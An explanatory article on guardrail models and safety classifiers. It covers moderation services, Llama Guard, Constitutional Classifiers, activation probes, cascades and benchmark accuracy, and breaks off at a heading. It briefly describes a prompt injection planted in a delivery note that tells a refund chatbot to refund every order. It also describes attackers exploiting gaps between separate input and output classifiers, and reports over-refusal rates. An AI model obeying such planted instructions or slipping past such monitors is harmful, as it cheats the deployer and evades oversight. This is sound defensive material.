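# Safety Classifiers and Guardrail Models in AI Application Risk Management

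## What is a guardrail model, and where does it sit in an AI application?

A guardrail model is a language model that checks the text or images passing through an AI application against a written policy. If a message or a reply breaks the policy, the application can block it, change it, send it to another model or hand it to a person. The main model, which does the application's work, is usually a large language model (LLM) like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Most chat applications now run such checks on live traffic, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of AI developers and researchers.

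A safety classifier is any model that labels content as breaking or not breaking a policy, usually with a score. A guardrail consists of a check and the action that follows from its result. A guardrail model is a language model that acts as the classifier in a guardrail. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. It places guardrails outside the main model, where they monitor and control its traffic without changing its weights, the numbers produced by training.

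### One request through a customer-service chatbot

A retailer might have a chatbot that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a parcel never came, pastes in a card number and asks for the money back.

The application first sends this message to an input classifier, which reads only the prompt. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, from the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails software library, lists the usual jobs at this stage: content safety, jailbreak detection, keeping to the topic and masking personal data. Not all of these concern harm. In an example from *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary of OpenAI's advice to developers, someone asks a customer-service agent how tall the Empire State Building is, and a relevance classifier would flag the question as off-topic. The parcel message is on topic and harmless, but it contains a card number. NVIDIA's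 *Guardrails Process* explains that an input check can reject a message or alter it. Here, the application masks the number and lets the rest through.

The application then fetches the retailer's refund terms from its document store, and a retrieval check can drop passages from untrusted sources. Next, the main model proposes a tool call, which is a request to another program, here the order database. A classifier can inspect the call before it runs and the database's response after it returns. The response needs checking because outsiders may have written parts of it. A delivery note, for example, could contain a planted instruction telling the chatbot to refund every order on the account, which is called a prompt injection. Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, Foundry, supports four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The tool call and tool response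 checkpoints are still in preview and available only for agents, which are applications that act through tools.

Finally, the main model drafts its reply. An output classifier checks the reply alone, while an exchange classifier checks it together with the preceding conversation. The customer should receive the reply only after this check. However, the moderation scores that OpenAI returns with a generated reply arrive only once the full text exists, so if a retailer streams the reply as the model produces it, the customer has already seen anything the classifier flags.

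Checking the model's output as well as the user's input matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Even a perfect input classifier would have passed the question, because only the answer contains criminal advice.

Blocking is the most familiar action: the application discards the message or reply and shows a stock refusal. Microsoft also lets developers annotate content, which attaches the verdict and lets the content through, but for agents the only option is to annotate and block. Rerouting is a newer option. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that send flagged requests from the company's Fable 5 model to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Opus 5 has similar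 automatic switching, which users can turn off, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. If they do, a flag pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry or manually send it to a less capable model.

An application can also escalate a case to a human reviewer, act against the account that sent the message, or log the verdict. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. The choice of action matters for the retailer because a customer whose complaint mentions wanting to die needs a person, and an error message may be the worst response.

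### Refusals, fixed rules and permissions

The main model can also refuse a request itself, because its developer trained it to. Microsoft's classroom exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* shows the difference. A request for help with a bank robbery getaway may return an error from the filter. A request for an offensive joke about Scotsmen may pass the filter but still be refused, because the model "may 'self-censor'" as a result of its training. The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the model into an application and answers for its use, has more control over the filter, which has an adjustable setting, than over the model's refusals, which come from weights that somebody else trained. Wang and colleagues point out that a jailbreak has to get past both the filter and the model's own refusal.

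The boundary between a guardrail model and the main model is not always clear, because a main model can also classify its own output. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of twenty controls on models in use, counts this as a form of output filtering.

Fixed rules, such as a list of banned phrases or a check that an order number has ten digits, use no machine learning and always give the same result for the same text. Wang and colleagues class such rules as one type of guardrail, alongside those built on statistical classifiers and those built on LLMs. Rules take little compute, but they catch only what someone has written down. Similarly, François and colleagues describe tools that compare images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material; these miss new or synthetic images that no one has fingerprinted yet.

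Permissions limit what the chatbot can do, whatever anyone writes to it. Ansari separates output filtering from access control, from rules on which actions an agent may take, and from sandboxing, which runs tools in an isolated environment. Suppose the refund tool rejects any amount above $100 unless a staff member approves it. No message can change that limit, whereas a classifier looking for manipulative refund requests would catch only some of them. Permissions and classifiers are easy to confuse because the same product often includes both, but a deployer who can use a permission should generally not rely on a classifier for the same job.

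### From moderation services to guardrail models

OpenAI opened its Moderation endpoint, a web service that other programs can call, in August 2022. In *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues offered it free, at first only for content generated through OpenAI's own interface. Their technical paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), set out five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They needed OpenAI's own traffic to train the classifier well because models trained on public datasets did badly on real prompts.

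Meta introduced Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan and colleagues had found existing moderation services inadequate as guardrails. None of the services distinguished the risk in a user's question from the risk in an assistant's answer. Each enforced a fixed policy, and developers could not retrain any of them because the suppliers kept the weights. The underlying models were also small. Meta built Llama Guard by further training a seven-billion-parameter language model on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Developers could change the categories by editing the policy text in the model's instructions, and Meta released the weights.

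Developers can use hosted services, downloadable models, frameworks, or a combination of these. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is still the standard hosted example. Since 2024, it has run on a version of GPT-4o and accepted images as well as text (OpenAI, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories that OpenAI defines.

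Shieldstral is a downloadable guardrail model that the French company Mistral released in August 2026. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it has three billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. The application developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor, and the model returns a continuous score.

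NeMo Guardrails is a framework that runs checks around the main model in order, and its verdicts are only as good as the checks a developer adds. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a version in which one call takes a message through the input checks, the main model and the output checks, and another runs the checks without generating a reply, which is useful for testing. For the retailer, a developer might add NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B*, which can be trained to keep a customer-service bot from drifting into casual conversation.

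### Counting a classifier's mistakes

Suppose the retailer's chatbot receives 1,000 messages, 20 of which break the policy. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 20 of 1,000 messages, or 2%. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly, here 67 of 1,000, or 6.7%.

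Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful. Here it is 18 of 67, or 27%, so nearly three in four of the flags fall on messages that broke no rule. This surprises people who have just read "90%" and "5%". Writing *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is small, there are so many harmless messages that false positives far outnumber true detections even if *f* is low. Real base rates can be far below 2%. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the prompts they sampled, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At a base rate of 0.04%, the retailer's classifier would flag 36 of the 40 harmful messages in every 100,000, along with about 5,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 0.7%.

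The classifier flags a message when its score is above the threshold. If the retailer raises the threshold, the classifier flags fewer messages of both kinds, perhaps 14 of the 20 harmful ones and 10 of the 980 harmless ones. Precision rises to 58% and the detection rate falls to 70%. The better setting depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which the classifier's scores don't measure.

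### The vocabulary of risk

François and colleagues define a hazard as a source or cause of potential harm, and a harm as the unwanted outcome. Risk combines the likelihood of that outcome with its severity. A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood or the severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains with controls in place.

In the retailer's case, one hazard is that the chatbot can look up any order by its number. The harm might be a stalker learning a customer's home address. An output classifier that catches addresses makes this less likely, but it doesn't reduce the severity of a leak it misses. Hiding addresses from the chatbot would remove the hazard. If the retailer keeps the lookup and relies on the classifier, the residual risk includes the leaks that the classifier misses and any harm that the policy's writers did not anticipate.

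Measuring that remainder takes other work. In red-teaming, people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail. Runtime monitoring is watching a deployed system's traffic and actions over time to detect and respond to problems. In an audit, someone who didn't build the system examines whether the evidence supports its owners' claims.

### Who controls what

The retailer may well have bought its main model and its classifier from different companies. The main model's provider controls that model's training, including its refusals, and any filters on the provider's own servers. Providers differ in how much of this customers can see or change. In Ansari's comparison, Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its servers, where customers see little of the process, while Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm but keeps its filters for child sexual abuse material and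 personal data fixed. Microsoft lets only approved customers turn off content filters for the models it sells directly.

The guardrail supplier controls the classifier's training data, its default categories and, for a hosted service, the timing of updates. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that policies built on the model's scores may need recalibration. A threshold of 0.8 that suited the retailer in spring could flag a different share of messages by autumn. A downloaded model doesn't change until the deployer replaces it, but the deployer has to run it and keep it current.

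The deployer decides most of the rest: what the policy forbids, where the checks run, how high to set the thresholds, what happens after a flag and what the chatbot has permission to do. The settings need careful reading. In Foundry, "Low" flags content of low severity and above, so it catches the most, but Microsoft's documentation calls it the least restrictive level. A guardrail assigned to an agent also fully overrides the one on the underlying model. If the retailer gives its agent a new guardrail without a violence check, the agent's traffic isn't scanned for violence, even though the model's own guardrail still has that check switched on.

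## How does a safety classifier reach its verdict, and what does it cost to run?

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers can turn one into a safety classifier by training it to read a policy and a conversation and give its verdict as the next token. Some newer guardrail models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The cheapest design attaches a small classifier to numbers that the main model already computes, so it needs no second language model. The cost of a check varies by a factor of thousands between these designs, so the choice of design largely determines how much traffic a deployer can afford to check.

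### A verdict in one token

Llama Guard shows the basic method. Inan and colleagues built its prompt from four parts: a numbered list of categories with a description of what each one forbids, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the format of the answer. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the numbers of the categories that the text breaks. Each word is a single token, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" serves as the score. The application can compare this score with a threshold without waiting for more text. To get a separate score for each category, a developer has to run the model once per category, with only that category in the prompt.

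The labelled examples started as prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness. Inan and colleagues had a Llama model answer them, sometimes complying and sometimes refusing, and Meta's in-house red team labelled both the prompts and the answers. Three-quarters of the examples went into training, which took about 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about planning crimes in the full set and only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

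A model trained this way could memorise Meta's categories and ignore the list in its prompt. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues randomly deleted some of the categories that the text did not violate from some training prompts. In other examples, they deleted every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. The model therefore learned that a request for an illegal gun is "safe" under a policy that doesn't mention weapons. Custom policies depend on this behaviour, but it also means the model will probably let through anything the deployer forgets to list.

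### Reasoning over the deployer's own policy

Older classifiers, including those behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint, infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples and never receive its text, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Changing the policy therefore means retraining them. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy and the content together, write out their reasoning and then give a conclusion. A retailer could write a rule that customers may complain about a courier but may not post the courier's name or number plate, and apply it the same day without labelled examples. If the verdicts looked wrong, the retailer could use the reasoning to find the ambiguous sentence in the policy and rewrite it.

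OpenAI had already built an internal version, Safety Reasoner, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when its policy judgments matched a human expert's. The public models have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters and handle only text. Developers can set the models' reasoning effort to low, medium or high, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025).

Reasoning takes a lot of compute because a model generates text one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. Llama Guard's score is ready after one generated token, while a written argument may take hundreds. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. To limit this, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. It sometimes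 runs the reasoning alongside the reply instead of before it, so that users don't wait but OpenAI can still step in. The extra compute does not always improve accuracy. OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Such a classifier may well be the better choice when the policy is stable and traffic is heavy.

Much of the time a guardrail model spends on reasoning may go to writing it out. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) started with a model that writes the best harmless reading of a prompt, then the best harmful reading, then a comparison. They trained a second model to replace this text with 32 special tokens, which it processes in a single pass. The second model ran 19.4 times faster than the first on single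 requests and 10.9 times faster on batches of 50, with little change in accuracy. On a measure that combines precision and detection rate, it scored 88.0 on one benchmark and 88.9 on another, compared with 87.2 and 89.1 for the first model.

The fast model can also write an explanation on request, but it does so only after reaching its verdict, so the explanation has no effect on the verdict. Islam and colleagues point out that even ordinary written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model reached its decision. A deployer can use these explanations to debug a policy, but they are weak evidence of why the model blocked a particular customer.

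### Training data from a written constitution

Labels from human experts are slow to collect and, for weapons-related content, hazardous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic instead generates the examples from the policy, which it calls a constitution. The constitution lists both harmful and harmless categories. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to Anthropic's blog post about the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

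A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests generates queries across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another model filters out any remaining refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds further jailbreak attempts. Contractors supply ordinary harmless queries. Anthropic then fine-tunes a language model on the whole collection, continuing its training on this narrower task.

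Sharma and colleagues consider the constitution's list of permitted categories essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. If every chemistry question in the training data were about weapons, the simplest rule for a classifier to learn would be to block all chemistry questions. Sharma's team used no customer traffic for the harmless examples, whereas OpenAI's 2022 team needed its own traffic to train its moderation classifier well.

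Their system had two classifiers. The input classifier gave its verdict as a next token, much as Llama Guard does. The output classifier had to work while the reply was streaming, so they gave its language model an extra output layer that produces a number, and after every token this number estimated whether the complete reply would turn out harmful. With *y* as the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and *p*ₜ as the score after token *t*, training minimised

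λ × (text-prediction loss) + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The text-prediction term, weighted by λ, preserves the model's ability to process language.

This loss penalises a low score on the opening words of a harmful reply, even though those words are usually harmless. Sharma and colleagues therefore shifted the loss gradually, over the first three-quarters of training, from the score at each token to the highest score so far. The highest score suits streaming because the application can't reverse its decision once it has cut off a reply. Using it from the start would have made training unstable, because the model would have learned from only one token at a time.

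Stopping an output partway helps only if it happens before the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 outputs from automated jailbreak attempts, cutting each one off where the output classifier would have. In 117 of them (1.17%), the user would already have received harmful information.

Their first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for practical use. For the next version, they extended the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose thresholds that detected the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from a public collection. The new version raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

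The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 of them, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The overhead figure is an estimate from list prices and token counts. In the sample behind it, the average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average output about 600, so input made up 97% of the text the classifiers processed. An application with short prompts and long answers would have a different overhead.

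### Reading the reply in context

When separate classifiers check the input and output, the output classifier can miss harm that depends on the prompt. For example, "Yes, double the amount is fine" is harmless in reply to a question about flour but dangerous in reply to one about a child's medicine. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had exploited this gap. They replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which first evaluates the prompt alone, then evaluates the reply alongside the prompt after each batch of tokens.

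The existing input classifier did the new job well without special training, and the application could store the classifier's computation on the prompt and reuse it for each new batch of tokens. Red-teaming found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query as with the older pair of classifiers. However, a Haiku-sized model now processed every reply instead of a smaller one, and the classifiers used 50% more compute.

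### What a cascade saves

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed with a cascade of two classifiers. The first used less compute and checked every exchange, and the second, a better classifier, checked only those that the first had flagged. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block anyone, so they could set that stage's threshold low enough to flag nearly all the attacks from their internal red-teaming.

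Let the second-stage classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The first-stage model was about a third of the size and cost of the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange is then

0.33 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43

This is less than half the compute needed to run the better classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or about 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. They measured a larger overall saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but attribute a factor of 3 to the updated second-stage classifier alone. The cascade therefore contributed a factor of roughly 1.8, a little below the 2.3 implied by the simple sum.

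Because the first stage accounts for 77% of the total, the largest further savings would come from making it cheaper to run. Having it pass on 5% of traffic instead of 10% would reduce the total only from 0.43 to 0.38, while making it nearly free would reduce the total to 0.10.

### A probe on the main model's activations

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use and the software then normally discards. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Cunningham and colleagues use the formula

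*p* = σ(*W*ᵀψ + *b*)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, taken from every layer and joined end to end. *W* is a list of learned weights of the same length, and *W*ᵀψ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Adding the constant *b* gives the logit, *z*, which σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 3 gives 0.95, and −3 gives 0.05.

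A classifier that uses the model's own activations needs little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless conversation, and in a streaming system one false alarm ends the reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logits over a window of 16 tokens during training. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. The token with the high logit would score above 0.999 on its own, but the average of all 16 logits is −3.25, which gives a score of about 0.04. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In live use they switched to a running average that gives recent tokens more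 weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

They also had to deal with the innocent opening of a harmful reply. Imagine two conversations that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful. The labels apply to whole conversations, so the same paragraph appears in the training data once as harmful and once as harmless, and an ordinary loss would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout it. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token's share of the loss by

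*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged logit at token *t*, the sum runs over all the token positions that count towards the loss, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest logits. They set τ to 1. If a harmful conversation had only two such positions, with averaged logits of −4 and 3, the weights would be about 0.1% and 99.9%. The probe could then give the opening a low score at almost no penalty, as long as it scored the harmful part high. In a harmless conversation, the same formula concentrates the penalty on whichever token came closest to a false alarm.

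In a test on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe stopped more attacks than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as many as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging and weighting each helped, and using both helped most. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block anyone by itself.

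### The probe and the classifier together

In the final system, a probe scores every exchange as the main model generates its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined logit is −0.25, which gives a score of 0.44. A strongly negative classifier logit can therefore outweigh a moderately positive probe logit.

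The probe adds information as well as saving money. Its rankings of jailbreak attempts matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than another text classifier's did, which suggests that the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair of classifiers on the same data they used to score the pair, which inflates the results a little. Equal weights did almost as well, though, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on that choice.

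The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Since its own cost is close to zero, the average cost per exchange is about 0.055 units, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This is a factor of 7.9, and Cunningham and colleagues report roughly 8. Their figures for the four systems are:

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
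| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the compute used to serve Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This percentage depends on the main model as well as the guardrail, so the same second-stage classifier would add proportionally more to a model that takes less compute to run.

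Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this drop is much less well established than the saving in computing because the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over the unguarded model, measured in a small sample with a policy on chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the flag rate over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with a policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it includes any requests that the system was right to flag. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older pair on live traffic, it refused 0.073%. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

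Other deployers can't assume a flag rate of 0.05%, because the rate depends on how much ordinary work resembles what the policy forbids. Anthropic expected its biology classifiers for Fable 5 to produce many false positives at launch, and accepted them because misuse of that model in biology could be catastrophic.

### Probes elsewhere, and their hidden costs

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. One setting of this cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

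The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of tokens obscures a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that use the highest-scoring token or short window instead of an average. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from Reflection AI that has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. For training, the researchers had a language model divide each conversation into separate requests, actions and explanations and label each piece, rather than the conversation as a whole. This produced over a million labelled pieces. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations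 in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7%. The probe had been trained for this task, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt describing the policy. On isolated cybersecurity requests, which look less like the probe's training data, the language models were better at separating harmful from harmless at low false positive rates.

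Alfano and colleagues also measured how a probe affects the performance of a working server. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on its own GPU, the server's output fell by only 0.6%. But the probe's GPU was in addition to the four running the main model, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of those four, total output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues define extra delay as the response time with the guardrail minus the response time without it. For a deployer, this measure is more useful than the number of operations, which can be a misleading guide to performance on a working server.

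Some of the delay depends on how developers choose to run the classifier. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that can run a probe inline, where it can stop the reply before the next token, or in parallel, where it adds no delay to the response. An inline probe also needs a rule for when it doesn't return a result in time. The application can fail open and let the text through, or fail closed and stop it. A retailer's application might fail open on off-topic questions and closed on refunds.

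Probes also need upkeep because their weights are specific to the activations of the model they were trained on, whereas a text classifier can be reused with a different main model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines whether a probe stays valid after its main model changes, which earlier research had not tested systematically. A cautious deployer would recheck the probe after every update. Using a probe also requires access to the main model's activations. A retailer that rents its main model through a web service usually lacks that access, so it must rely on the provider's probes or pay for a text classifier.

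### How errors combine across layers

Most applications have several layers, and any of them may be able to block. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first let through, and together they miss 1%. But if the second also misses half of the messages that the first missed, together they miss 5%. The second filter has then halved the misses, where the independent calculation promised a tenfold cut. In general,

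combined miss rate = (first filter's miss rate) × (share of those misses that the second also misses)

Filters tend to miss the same harmful content when they have similar training data or the same gap in their policies. In a sample of prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time with an input classifier alone and 0.5% of the time when an output classifier was added. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. Deployers rarely know this share for their own layers, and multiplying the vendors' miss rates is not a substitute for measuring it.

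False positives go the other way. If two independent filters each flag 1% of harmless messages and either can block, the application blocks 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, of harmless messages. A strict cascade, which blocks only when both stages flag, reverses the pattern:

| Two independent filters, each with 10% misses and 1% false positives | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
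| Either can block | 1% | 1.99% |
| Both must flag | 19% | 0.01% |

The later stages of a cascade never see harmful content that the first stage misses, so the first stage needs a much lower threshold for flagging content than it would if used alone. This is why OpenAI runs high-recall classifiers before Safety Reasoner, and why Cunningham and colleagues let their lightweight first-stage classifier send a tenth of all traffic to the next stage.

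The retailer's chatbot could run five checks on a single request, covering the message, the retrieved documents, the tool call, the tool's response and the reply. If each check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, together they will block 4.9%. To keep the total under 1%, the retailer would need to keep each check's false-positive rate to about 0.2%.

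## How accurate are guardrail models, and what do benchmark scores tell a deployer?

A deployer needs an error rate for each check to work out how many harmless requests a set of checks will block. These rates usually come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled examples on which researchers test many models. In recent comparisons, the best open guardrail models caught more than 80% of harmful prompts, while some well-known ones caught a third or less. But a model can rank near the top of one benchmark and near the bottom of another, and a deployer can't work out from a high score how many flags will be right on live traffic.

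### Fourteen models on one test set

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 downloadable models on 79,331 English prompts, 54.7% of which counted as harmful. The prompts covered eight categories, including violence, self-harm, threats and profanity. The table shows six of the models, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

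| Model | Parameters | Detection rate | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (Alibaba) | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
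| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by detection rate because they consider a miss more harmful than a false alarm. Qwen Guard ranks first, but it also flagged almost half of the harmless prompts. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have ranked higher, because its detection rate would have been 100%.

Much of Qwen Guard's lead comes from how Harsh and colleagues counted one of its labels. The model labels each prompt "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and they counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard would have ranked tenth, catching 46.8% of the harmful prompts with a precision of 89.1%. Its false positive rate would have been about 7%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's, which allows a fairer comparison. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25% of the harmful prompts, so Qwen Guard would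 still be clearly better on this test set, but by much less than its original 84% suggests.

The labels are open to question. About 85% of the prompts are beginnings of sentences from web pages, which Google's Perspective API, an older moderation service, had scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues labeled a prompt harmful if its score was above 0.5, so a model's accuracy on these prompts largely measures its agreement with another classifier. When they raised this threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of prompts labeled harmful fell from 90.6% to 24.5%, and Qwen Guard's precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8%, although its classifications had not changed. The ranking of the leading models changed less than their scores.

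Some of the misses also reflect differences in policy. Llama Guard 4 flagged 81% of the violent prompts and 12% of the profane ones. Many applications permit swearing, and a model trained to allow it scores lower on this benchmark as a result.

### Prompts, reasoning and replies

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when the answer is a refusal. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guardrail models on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses. They collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and ran them through four reasoning models, two of which were modified to rarely refuse. This gave 5,000 usable sets of prompt, trace and response. Three other language models labelled each text by majority vote.

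Wu and colleagues report F1, a score that is high only when precision and detection rate are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

An F1 score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The last row of the table shows roughly what a classifier would score if it flagged every text, given the share of unsafe texts in each part of the benchmark.

| F1 (%) | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final responses |
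|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 8 billion parameters | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| Flagging everything | 73 | 63 | 62 |

For 14 of the 18 models, prompts were the easiest to judge and reasoning traces the hardest. WildGuard classifies prompts well, but on reasoning traces it scores lower than a classifier that flags everything. A deployer who wants to check a model's reasoning can't assume that a guardrail that scores well on prompts will also score well on reasoning traces.

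The guardrail models were also poor at pointing to the passage that justified a verdict. The best scored no more than 15 out of 100 for overlap with the reference passages. This matters if a person reviews the flag, because a long trace may contain only one harmful sentence.

The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard ranked 13th of 14 in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues and 6th of 18 on TRACE's prompts. The two benchmarks define harm differently, and TRACE may be easier in one respect. Its harmful prompts come from a safety test collection and its harmless ones from ordinary chatbot conversations, so a classifier can sort some of them correctly by recognising the style of a test prompt.

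### A comparison with a vendor as partner

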